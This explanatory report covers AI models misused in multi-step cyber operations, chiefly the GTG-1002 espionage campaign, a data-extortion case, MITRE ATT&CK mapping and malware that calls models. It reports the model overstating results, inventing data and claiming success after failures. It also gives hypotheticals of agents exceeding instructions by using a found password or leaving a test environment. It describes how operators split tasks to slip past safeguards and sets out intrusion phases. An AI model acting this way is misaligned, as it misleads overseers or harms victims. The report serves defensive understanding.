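# How AI models are misused in multi-step cyber operations

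## What does multi-step misuse of an AI model in a cyber operation mean?

Multi-step misuse of an AI model in a cyber operation means that the model carries out a chain of connected actions towards an attacker's goal. The attacker gives the model an aim and software to use. The model gathers information about the target, acts on it, reads the results and picks the next step. In single-prompt misuse, a person asks for one thing, such as a deceptive email, and does the rest alone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a well-known multi-step case, an espionage campaign in September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, a US company.

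### Models, agents and scaffolds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. On its own, such a model mostly takes in text and produces text, so it can write a program but cannot run it. In tool use, other software lets the model run programs, search the web or query a database, and returns the results to the model.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on earlier results. The programmer Simon Willison defines it more briefly as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the model carries out steps whose order a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out the order itself. Agents therefore suit problems where nobody can predict how many steps will be needed. Breaking into a computer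 system is such a problem, because the intruder rarely knows beforehand what they will find inside.

A harmless example shows how the loop works. An online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders, and its programmer asks an agent to find and fix the fault, without saying which files to open or how many attempts to make. The agent searches the code for the places that calculate tax, opens two files and runs the shop's automated tests. One test fails. The agent changes a line based on the error message and runs the tests again. A different test fails, so it undoes part of the change and tries something else. Once every test passes, it stops and writes a short summary for the programmer to check.

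Anthropic explains that coding suits agents because they can check their solutions with automated tests and use the results to improve the next attempt. Parts of an intrusion offer the same kind of feedback. For example, an agent that tries a password can see whether it opens the account.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It can also set limits, such as a maximum number of attempts or a point where a person must approve the next action. With a good scaffold, the same model can achieve much more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions outside researchers who reportedly used scaffolds to elicit stronger cyber abilities from some models than pre-release tests had measured. However, a mistake in an early step of the loop can spoil everything that follows.

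Multi-step misuse can still involve people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### The attack lifecycle and the MITRE framework

Breaking into a network involves several stages, which security specialists call the attack lifecycle or "kill chain". Suppose a criminal group wants the customer records of an insurance company. It begins with reconnaissance, finding out who works there, what systems the company runs and which of them face the internet. Some of this is passive, like reading the company's job advertisements, and some is active, like probing its servers. The group then prepares by acquiring the accounts, servers and malicious software it will need.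 The company may have noticed nothing so far, since nobody has yet entered its network.

Next the group gets in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a public website, and runs its own code on a machine inside. That machine probably doesn't hold the customer records, so the group makes sure it can keep its access, obtains wider permissions, and hides from the company's security software or disables it. It collects more passwords, maps the network, and moves from one machine to others, which specialists call lateral movement. Throughout, it keeps a channel open to the machines it controls. Finally it gathers the records and copies them out, and it may also lock or destroy the originals to force a payment.

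The usual vocabulary for describing these operations comes from MITRE ATT&CK (the MITRE framework), a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning the attacker's aim at that moment, and a technique as the "how", a way of reaching that aim. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email to an employee is one technique for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of the framework has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks. The table sorts the current tactics into the stages of the insurance example.

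| Stage | Tactics in the MITRE framework |
|---|---|
| Learning about the target | Reconnaissance |
| Preparing | Resource development |
| Getting in | Initial access; execution (running malicious code) |
| Staying in and avoiding notice | Persistence (keeping the foothold); privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions); stealth; defense impairment |
| Spreading through the network | Credential access (stealing names and passwords); discovery (learning the layout); lateral movement |
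| Controlling, taking and damaging | Command and control; collection; exfiltration (copying data out); impact |

MITRE doesn't treat the tactics in the table as ordered, and a real intrusion may skip some or repeat others. For example, an attacker who finds a new password late in the operation may well go back to exploring. In April 2026, MITRE split "defense evasion" into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so studies based on the older version refer to 14 tactics.

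The framework has a more serious gap for AI agents. It is based mainly on public reports of past incidents, and it catalogues single actions with little on how attackers combine them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used the framework to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The median account used 16 techniques. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the highest possible risk score and used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable range. The group differed from them in using a scaffold that let the model chain techniques without a person choosing each one, and the framework had no entry for that. MITRE's October release has since gone some way towards addressing the gap by adding techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

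### Dual-use work, intent and permission

Most of the actions in the lifecycle also have legitimate uses. A company that wants to know its weaknesses can hire specialists to attack it, which is called a penetration test. The testers scan the same servers as a thief would, try the same flaws and move through the same network, then give the company a list of things to repair. Such work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the cyber abilities of advanced general models as inherently dual-use. An agent that finds unknown flaws in critical software is beneficial when responsible defenders control it but dangerous when criminals do.

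So whether someone is misusing a model often depends on their intent and permission, not on the action itself. A network scan is a service if the network's owner ordered it, but the same scan may be the start of a crime if the owner didn't consent. The model works from what the user tells it and has no sure way to check who owns the servers. But if developers make it refuse everything that resembles an attack, they take a useful tool away from defenders, a drawback that Bengio and colleagues stress. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks some requests outright on its most capable models, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft, and sends riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies defenders.

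A case can be worrying even when the user means no harm. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally creates a working attack program that can spread by itself. The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero, as the threat would be for a user with no ill intent. Guru and colleagues instead add the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact, so the accidental program still gets a score above zero. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case is and can't be used to predict whether an attack would succeed.

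In misuse, a person with a harmful aim directs the model, and the model serves that aim. Two other situations can look the same on a screen. In the first, a model acts beyond its instructions. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's tax fault lacks permission to open a file, comes across a colleague's password and uses it. The programmer hasn't misused the agent, because nobody asked for an intrusion; the fault lies in how the agent pursued a legitimate goal. An agent that leaves the closed environment of its own test is also acting beyond its instructions. The second situation is an authorised test, in which researchers ask a model to attack systems whose owners have agreed to it, often a mock network built for the purpose. This isn't misuse, even if the model breaks in and takes everything.

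One episode can fall into more than one of these categories. If an agent in an authorised test reaches the computer of someone who never consented, the test becomes a case of a model exceeding its instructions. A criminal's agent can also do things the criminal didn't ask for.

### Three kinds of evidence

AI developers publish reports on accounts that they have banned. A developer can see what the user asked for and what the model did in reply, so these reports are the best source on how attackers divide the work between themselves and the model. Their main weakness is that they cover only selected cases. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that the company banned for such misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those for which it had enough detail to classify the activity. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel ones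 and states that they are not typical. A developer may also be unable to follow an attack once the user leaves its service. For example, it may know that someone built malicious software but never learn whether they used it. It also cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Investigations of break-ins start with the victim. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, a US telecoms company, analyses thousands of incidents using data from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and others. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. Investigators can establish how the intruder got in, what the intruder took and how much damage followed. They have much more difficulty seeing what part AI played,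 because a command from a model can look exactly like one that a person typed. Attackers do sometimes leave traces of their AI use. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two intrusion campaigns in Latin America and found that the operators of one had set up their own AI chat software on the computers from which they ran the operation. The total number of recorded attacks is weaker evidence, because a rise may come from AI but may also come from better detection, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

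In controlled tests, researchers give a model a prepared task and record every step. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of these tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyber abilities, among other subjects, in leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. Tests can compare models under equal conditions and include models that the public can't yet use. But they measure ability, which is weak evidence of what criminals actually do. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model will look too strong if the test questions were in its training data, and too weak if it runs in a poor scaffold. Most of the tests they reviewed examined isolated skills, and success at finding flaws in visible source code did not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker can't see.

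### Two meanings of "before deployment"

The common claim that multi-step misuse appears mainly "before deployment" is ambiguous, because "deployment" can refer to an attacker deploying an attack or a developer deploying a model. Bengio and colleagues use the word in both senses. They write of adversaries who develop and then deploy their attack capabilities, and their glossary defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use.

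If deployment means launching the attack, the claim is that attackers use models mostly for reconnaissance and preparation, and less once they are inside a network. The boundary between preparation and attack is slightly blurred, because probing a company's servers already involves contact with them. The MITRE framework counts such scanning as reconnaissance, which comes before entry.

If deployment means releasing the model, the claim is that multi-step attacks show up mainly in pre-release tests. "Misuse" may not be the right word for these, because outsiders can hardly misuse a model they have no access to, and an authorised test shows what a model could do for an attacker without involving one.

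A case can fit one meaning and not the other. A criminal who has a public model write malicious software but never sends it to anyone is acting before the attack but after the model's release. A tester who has an unreleased model break into a mock company and copy its files has carried out the whole attack before the model's release. This report later checks the first version of the claim against records of real misuse and the second against test results.

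## What does such an operation look like from start to finish?

The espionage campaign of September 2025 is one of the few cases in which a developer has described every phase of an attack. Anthropic released a 13-page report on it that November, naming the group behind it GTG-1002. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, added details in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the team that studies how people could misuse Anthropic's models, added more in his testimony to the US Congress in December 2025. The transcript appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The dispute over the case is largely about the fact that all three accounts come from Anthropic.

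### A forerunner in the summer of 2025

A few months earlier, the company had dealt with a criminal it labels GTG-2002. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), this person used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal only threatened to publish the data, whereas ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files.

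The model helped at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones and sorted the results by country and type of technology. During live break-ins, it identified the important machines and extracted passwords. It also wrote malicious software designed to evade antivirus programs, and suggested other approaches when the first attempts failed. The stolen material included bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents, and one victim was a defence contractor. The model read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes quoting exact figures from those records. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The model also drew up "profit plans" with fallback options, such as selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

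The published accounts leave it unclear who was in charge. In August, Anthropic said the model made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, it said that people in the same case were still "very much in the loop", directing the operation. The two descriptions may be compatible. Anthropic also said in August that the model provided real-time support and guidance during the break-ins, which suggests that a person started each task and read the results.

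By September that had changed. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group seeking intelligence rather than money, built software that carried the results of one step into the next, so people mostly had to approve or refuse at a few points. The model also found flaws in the targets and used them to get in, whereas the extortionist had started with remote-access connections that were already compromised. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among about 30 targets, compared with possibly 17 or more for the extortionist. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an attack can need less human work without succeeding more often.

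### The attackers' scaffold

Before starting the campaign, the operators needed a scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework. It linked copies of Claude Code to ordinary security programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Some copies coordinated the work and others carried out single tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The scaffold stored the state of each attack, so the operators could stop and resume days later without reconstructing what had happened.

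Most of the connected programs were free tools that penetration testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group developed little malicious software of its own and put its effort into joining the parts. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it.

Anthropic's account doesn't make clear how much the model decided and how much the programmers had fixed in advance. One passage describes the model breaking a complex attack into tasks for its sub-agents. In another, the model performs specific technical actions while the framework's "orchestration logic" manages the change from one phase to the next. The campaign may have combined a workflow with an agent, with the phases in a fixed order and the model free to choose how to carry out each one.

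### The six phases

People did nearly all the work in the first phase. An operator chose an organisation, entered it into the framework and started the run. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The operators hid their purpose from the model and divided the work into separate tasks. The framework then gave the model several targets to work on in parallel.

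The second phase was reconnaissance, which the model did with almost no guidance. For each target, it listed the systems it could find, examined how users logged in to them and noted possible weaknesses. It kept its information on each target separate, and its lists included hundreds of services. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems. It almost certainly had to be inside the network already to do this, so the phases must have overlapped.

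The findings then went back to the operators. Klein said that a person reviewed them before the model began testing for weaknesses. But according to the full report, the model needed human approval only for the later step from testing a flaw to exploiting it.

In the third phase, the model looked for a way in. Anthropic describes an example in which the model's part took between one and four hours. The model scanned the target, found a flaw, researched how attackers exploit such flaws and wrote a program to do it. It used responses from the target to check that the program would work, so it was already probing a live system before anyone approved the break-in. It then wrote up its findings with a recommendation, and a human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading this and approving the attack. The model then used its program to get in and started exploring the internal systems. The next phase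 began from this foothold and a first list of what the model could reach from it.

The fourth phase was credential theft and lateral movement. Once the operators had given permission, the model collected passwords and digital certificates from internal services and configuration files. It tried them on other systems, including databases and logging servers, and recorded which ones worked on each system and what access they gave. It used what it found to choose which systems to try next. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether the model could enter particularly sensitive systems.

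According to Anthropic, the model was most autonomous in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators had it search databases for proprietary information and sort what it found by intelligence value. In another timed example from the report, the model worked for two to six hours. It logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, identified the accounts with the widest permissions and created a hidden account for getting back in later. It then downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. An operator took 5 to 20 minutes to review the summary and approve the final selection of data to steal.

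In this example the download comes before the approval, which is a little odd. Anthropic writes that the data went to a "local system" but does not say whose. MITRE, which has since catalogued the campaign, takes this to mean that the model gathered the data in one place before anyone copied it out. But if the system belonged to the attackers, the operator approved the theft after it had happened.

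The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside all the others. The model kept structured notes on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, and the methods that had worked. Operators could use these notes to take over from one another or to restart after an interruption. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its continuing access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. What those teams did is not publicly known.

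### How much people did

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It inferred this from the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity. The model also took in far more data than it wrote as text, from which Anthropic concluded that it was analysing the stolen material itself rather than preparing explanations for a person to read.

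Anthropic's shorter public summary puts the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. The full report lists the main ones: whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to move through the network, and which data to take and keep. These decisions had the largest consequences, so someone who approves every break-in and every theft is still running the operation, even if there are few approvals and each takes five minutes.

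The percentages are also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. In the two timed examples, humans account for about 3 to 5% of the total time if one pairs the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, well below the headline figure of 10 to 20%. Either the examples leave out some human work, such as rechecking doubtful results, or the headline figure measures something other than time. The headline figure refers to tactical work, so it presumably excludes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part.

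Graham told Congress that, by a preliminary estimate, the model did the work of a 10-person team with one human manager, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. Neither mentioned a comparison with a real team doing the same job, so these figures are best taken as informed guesses by people who had seen the logs.

### The model's mistakes

Anthropic reports that the model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it also sometimes reported success when it had failed.

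The attackers had to check every result the model claimed, which took time and used some of the human attention that the framework was supposed to save. The false credentials are surprising, since an agent can test a password by trying it. If the operators couldn't trust the model even about passwords, they had good reason to keep a person at each major step. Judging whether a document is secret or valuable is harder than testing a password, and needs someone who knows what is already public.

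Anthropic hasn't said how often the errors occurred, how many hours the checking took, or whether a mistake ever ruined an intrusion. Most of the break-ins failed, but the company doesn't link this to the errors, and there may have been other causes, such as well-defended targets. In November 2025 it regarded the errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, a judgement about the models available at the time.

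### The objections of November 2025

Within days, many security researchers criticised the report, most commonly because nobody outside Anthropic could check its story. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another critic, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn. According to djnn, Anthropic's account had none of the details such a report normally includes, such as indicators of compromise, the attackers' tools and a mapping to the MITRE framework.

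The Stack compared the report with one that the security company Volexity published in October 2025 about a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity also concluded that its attackers used language models, which it inferred from external signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns. It did publish indicators, so a company can share more than Anthropic did. Klein said in the CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. Sharing them privately helps the recipients defend themselves, but doesn't help anyone else judge whether Anthropic's account is right.

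Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the case but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, compared with standard tools, and how often people had to step in. These are probably the most important gaps in the disclosure. Network scanners and password crackers were automatic long before language models existed, and including their work in a count of tactical work could make the model's contribution look larger than it was.

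Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how much this matters. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept. She saw a hybrid of human direction and advanced automation, and thought existing software could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected some overstatement, but thought several details were credible, including the invented findings and the small number of successful break-ins. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial. He thought the novelty was that the AI largely ran the sequence itself, which critics had missed by looking only at the individual techniques.

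Wilkes has the better of this particular argument, I think most readers of the full account would conclude, because Anthropic never claimed new techniques.

Graham later likewise told Congress that the campaign applied known methods at scale. Mitrokotsa's point about existing software is harder to answer without the details Easterly asked for.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, had a different doubt. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him refusing to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". The attackers may have succeeded partly because penetration testing is dual-use, so a model will help with many of its steps if the work seems legitimate. They also put unusual effort into hiding what they were doing.

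Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour existing companies. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open-weight models. But Anthropic did stand to gain. Its report recommends that security teams use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence, and Graham cited the campaign in Congress when arguing for limits on chip exports to China.

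The report also embarrassed Anthropic, because it showed that a hostile group had got past the company's safeguards and used its product to break into government agencies. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner pressed Graham on why the company took about two weeks to notice. A commercial motive is a weak reason to think that the campaign never happened, though it is a good reason to distrust the report's adjectives and round percentages.

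The public summary at first gave the model's speed as thousands of requests per second, which made the campaign sound more dramatic than it was. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". That is faster than a person can type but ordinary for software.

The attribution to China raised questions too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could run a private one. She suggested they may have wanted the world to notice. Graham said the hackers used Claude because it was among the best models available. As evidence for the attribution, he cited the infrastructure the group used to hide its connections, its choice of targets, and its habit of keeping Chinese working hours, with lunch breaks and national holidays off. Working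 hours are easy to fake, but Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

### What has come out since

In his congressional testimony, Graham made the claims more precise and, on the whole, more modest. He said that most of the attempted break-ins had failed and that the attack still needed a human operator at several decision points. He also told the committee that Anthropic had passed indicators to other leading AI developers.

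MITRE published a new version of its framework on 28 April 2026, and the security firm SCYTHE lists the campaign as one of four added in that version. Entry C0062 describes a "likely China nexus" actor and about 30 targets, and matches the group's actions to techniques in the framework. The entry supplies one of the things djnn had found missing and gives defenders a standard description to work from.

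MITRE's entry for the campaign is based on Anthropic's published account, so it is not independent confirmation. Every technique it lists cites Anthropic's full report. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre affiliated with MITRE, reproduces the entry's only two references, which are the full report and Anthropic's own summary of it. The entry also lacks some techniques that Guru and colleagues later attributed to the group from Anthropic's internal records, including using remote login services and packing stolen data into archives. These gaps are what one would expect if MITRE worked only from the published text.

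Guru and colleagues added in June 2026 that the victims included critical infrastructure as well as government bodies. But they work at Anthropic, and Klein is one of them. Independent confirmation would have to come from a victim or from investigators who had examined a victim's machines, and the November report names no victims.

The general method is easier to believe now than it was in November 2025, because the campaign is no longer the only example. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

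## How does it differ from misuse through a single prompt?

In single-prompt misuse, the attacker uses the model's answer, whereas in multi-step misuse, the model itself acts towards the attacker's goal. The number of messages is a poor way to tell them apart, because a person can spend a whole day asking a chatbot separate questions and still carry out every part of a break-in themselves. Five differences are more reliable.

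| Point | Single-prompt misuse | Multi-step misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker asks for | An answer | An outcome |
| Who acts | A person, using the answer | The model, through its tools |
| Feedback | The model learns what happened only if the person reports it | The model reads the result of each action and adjusts |
| Memory | The person carries information from one request to the next | The scaffold carries it |
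| Where the harm becomes visible | Often in one request | Often only in a session or a whole campaign |

### The five points in practice

An attacker who uses single prompts has to know what to ask, judge the answers and work out how to use them. Much of that can be left to the model in a multi-step operation, so different skills matter. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. This overstates the contrast a little, since building a good scaffold also takes technical skill.

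Other software always runs what the model writes, so the model counts as the one acting when no person has to approve or carry out its choice first. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people approved a few large decisions, but the model acted freely between them, so the campaign is multi-step misuse.

Single-prompt misuse can also involve feedback, but a person has to relay it. If code from a chatbot fails, the attacker can paste the error message into the chat and ask for a correction. The model receives only what the attacker thinks to pass on, and each round takes as long as the attacker needs to read, copy and type.

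Memory is separate from feedback. An agent could see the result of its last action but have lost what it learned an hour before, so some attackers add storage. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a suspected Chinese group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of its agents kept a lasting record of the exposed systems it had found and used it to decide which tool to run next.

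The least clear-cut of the five differences is where the harm becomes visible. A request to translate a polite business email looks harmless whoever sends it, but other single requests reveal a great deal about the operation behind them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

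### Why ordinary-looking steps can add up to an attack

Most steps of an intrusion also have legitimate uses, so a single request rarely shows whether the target's owner has given permission or what the user will do with the results.

Chaining makes this harder because the output of one step becomes the input of the next, and the harm can come from the connection. Similarly, two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together. A pharmacist who sees only one prescription has no reason to refuse it, and would need the patient's full record, rather than more knowledge of that one medicine, to spot the danger.

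In the GTG-1002 campaign, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", according to Anthropic. The operators arranged this deliberately, but even without deception, a harmful chain is hard to recognize when seen one step at a time. Filters that judge single requests can therefore miss it.

The steps don't have to be new, either. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. Security teams routinely look for the same issues.

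A multi-step operation gives a developer much more evidence of misuse than a single prompt, such as a request to translate one email. Each step adds to the record, which as a whole can reveal the attacker's targets and purpose even if no single entry does. Anthropic reported that the GTG-1002 attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

### What feedback does for reliability

A long chain of steps also breaks easily, and a simple calculation shows how much feedback helps. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real model or attack.

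Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the model gets only one attempt at each step, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So a model that gets nine steps out of ten right finishes only about one chain in eight.

Now suppose the model notices every failure and can retry once, and the retry also has a 90% chance of success, whatever went wrong the first time. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the chain as a whole does much better:

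0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The model now finishes about four in five chains, even though it is no better at any single attempt than before. Successful chains need fewer than two retries on average.

The improvement depends on the model detecting its failures. If it detects only half of them, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole chain about 32%. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the model sometimes reported success when it had failed, and a model that mistakes a failure for a success is unlikely to retry the step.

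The calculation is about feedback, so it would apply equally to a patient person retrying with a chatbot. An agent reduces the time and attention each retry takes. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, Google reported in September 2026 that criminals and state-backed hackers were building agents that troubleshoot failures themselves. One financially motivated attacker used a set of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

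The 82% also assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Real failures often share a cause. If a step failed because the server doesn't have the flaw the model is trying to exploit, the same attempt will fail again. If retries work only half of the time, the chain's success rate drops to about 36%, and if they never work, it drops back to 12%. A failed attempt can also make later steps harder, for instance by alerting the defenders. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to detect.

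Steps that aren't independent can also help the attacker. Suppose half of the targets are poorly defended, so that each step succeeds 98% of the time, and half are well defended, so that each step succeeds 82% of the time. The average is still 90% per step, but even without retries, the chain now succeeds about 34% of the time across all targets, and nearly all of the successes are against the poorly defended ones. This is more useful to a criminal who will break into any organisation than to a spy who needs a particular one.

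Real intrusions rarely consist of 20 required steps in a row. There may be several ways in, and an agent that reads why an attempt failed can try a different method. That is probably more likely to work than a plain retry, because a new method may avoid the cause of the failure.

### From productivity aid to malware that calls a model

Google's early evidence was almost entirely about people asking a model for help. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, released by Google Threat Intelligence Group in January 2025, covers government-backed attackers' use of the Gemini web application. Google identified groups from more than 20 countries, which mainly used Gemini to do research, fix faulty code, and write or translate text. They became more productive but did not develop novel capabilities. Google distinguished between using a model to speed up a campaign and instructing a model or agent to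 take a malicious action itself, and put the "overwhelming majority" of what it saw in the first category.

Some of these groups used Gemini at several stages of the attack lifecycle. Chinese groups, for example, asked about lateral movement and about getting data out of a network. Google's analysts compared them to an IT administrator trying to streamline or automate routine tasks. This isn't multi-step misuse if a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. The finding partly reflects where Google looked, since people go to a chat website to ask questions and a study of one was unlikely to find many agents.

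In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had begun to build calls to a model into malware, which requests code or commands from the model while running instead of containing everything from the start. Google presented this as a new phase of AI misuse. Sandra Joyce (2025), a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, was slightly more cautious in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware in active operations.

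Caution was reasonable, because the November report listed only five programs. Google had seen three of them in real operations. One was PROMPTSTEAL. Another, QUIETVAULT, stole access credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more. The third didn't call a model at all, but contained text meant to mislead AI-based security software.

APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. The program prompted an openly available model for commands that would collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then ran the commands "blindly", as Google put it, and sent what it had gathered to the attackers. The program did not return the results to the model, so the model could not correct a command that failed.

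PROMPTFLUX was only an experiment when Google found it, also in June 2025, and could not yet compromise a device. Its author wanted it to get new versions of its code from Gemini so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. In one variant, Gemini was supposed to rewrite the whole program every hour. Nothing in Google's description suggests that Gemini would have been told whether the previous version had escaped detection.

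HONESTCUE, malware that appeared in September 2025, asks Gemini for the source code of its next stage, which fetches and runs another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) judged the request "not malicious in its own right", since nothing in it would look suspicious to someone who didn't know where it came from. Google's analysts suspected that a single person or a small group was still testing the idea.

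PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET first identified, comes closest to an agent. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen. The model replies with the next action, such as a tap or a swipe. The program performs that action, then sends a description of the new screen. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the goal is separate from the fixed instructions and concluded that the developers probably meant the loop to serve several purposes. Early public reports mentioned only one narrow purpose, keeping the malicious app running.

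The table applies the five points to each program, going by Google's descriptions.

| Point | PROMPTFLUX | PROMPTSTEAL | HONESTCUE | PROMPTSPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an outcome | No, for code | No, for commands | No, for code | Yes |
| Acts without a person in between | By design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model sees the results | None reported | No | None reported | Yes |
| Information carries over | Partly: its own code | None reported | None reported | Partly: the goal |
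| Harm visible only beyond a single request | No, it asks for ways to evade antivirus software | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |

All four programs act on the model's answer without a person in between, or would if they worked as intended. This saves time but removes the only person who could have spotted a bad answer. Apart from PROMPTSPY, the programs otherwise resemble single-prompt misuse, with software replacing the person who copies the answer. PROMPTSPY has the full loop, but only for small tasks on one phone, and an attacker still has to get it onto the phone.

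Otto reports that by November 2026, Google was describing a set of agents that Russian-speaking hackers had used to find flaws, write programs to exploit them and launch the attacks, with nobody directing the individual stages. Google believes it was the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Until then, its analysts had mainly described AI speeding up work that people still directed.

### What single prompts still account for

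Misuse through a single prompt continues alongside multi-step misuse. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers most commonly use models as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting. This finding is about how common such use is more than how much damage it does, and one convincing email can be enough to get an intruder into a company.

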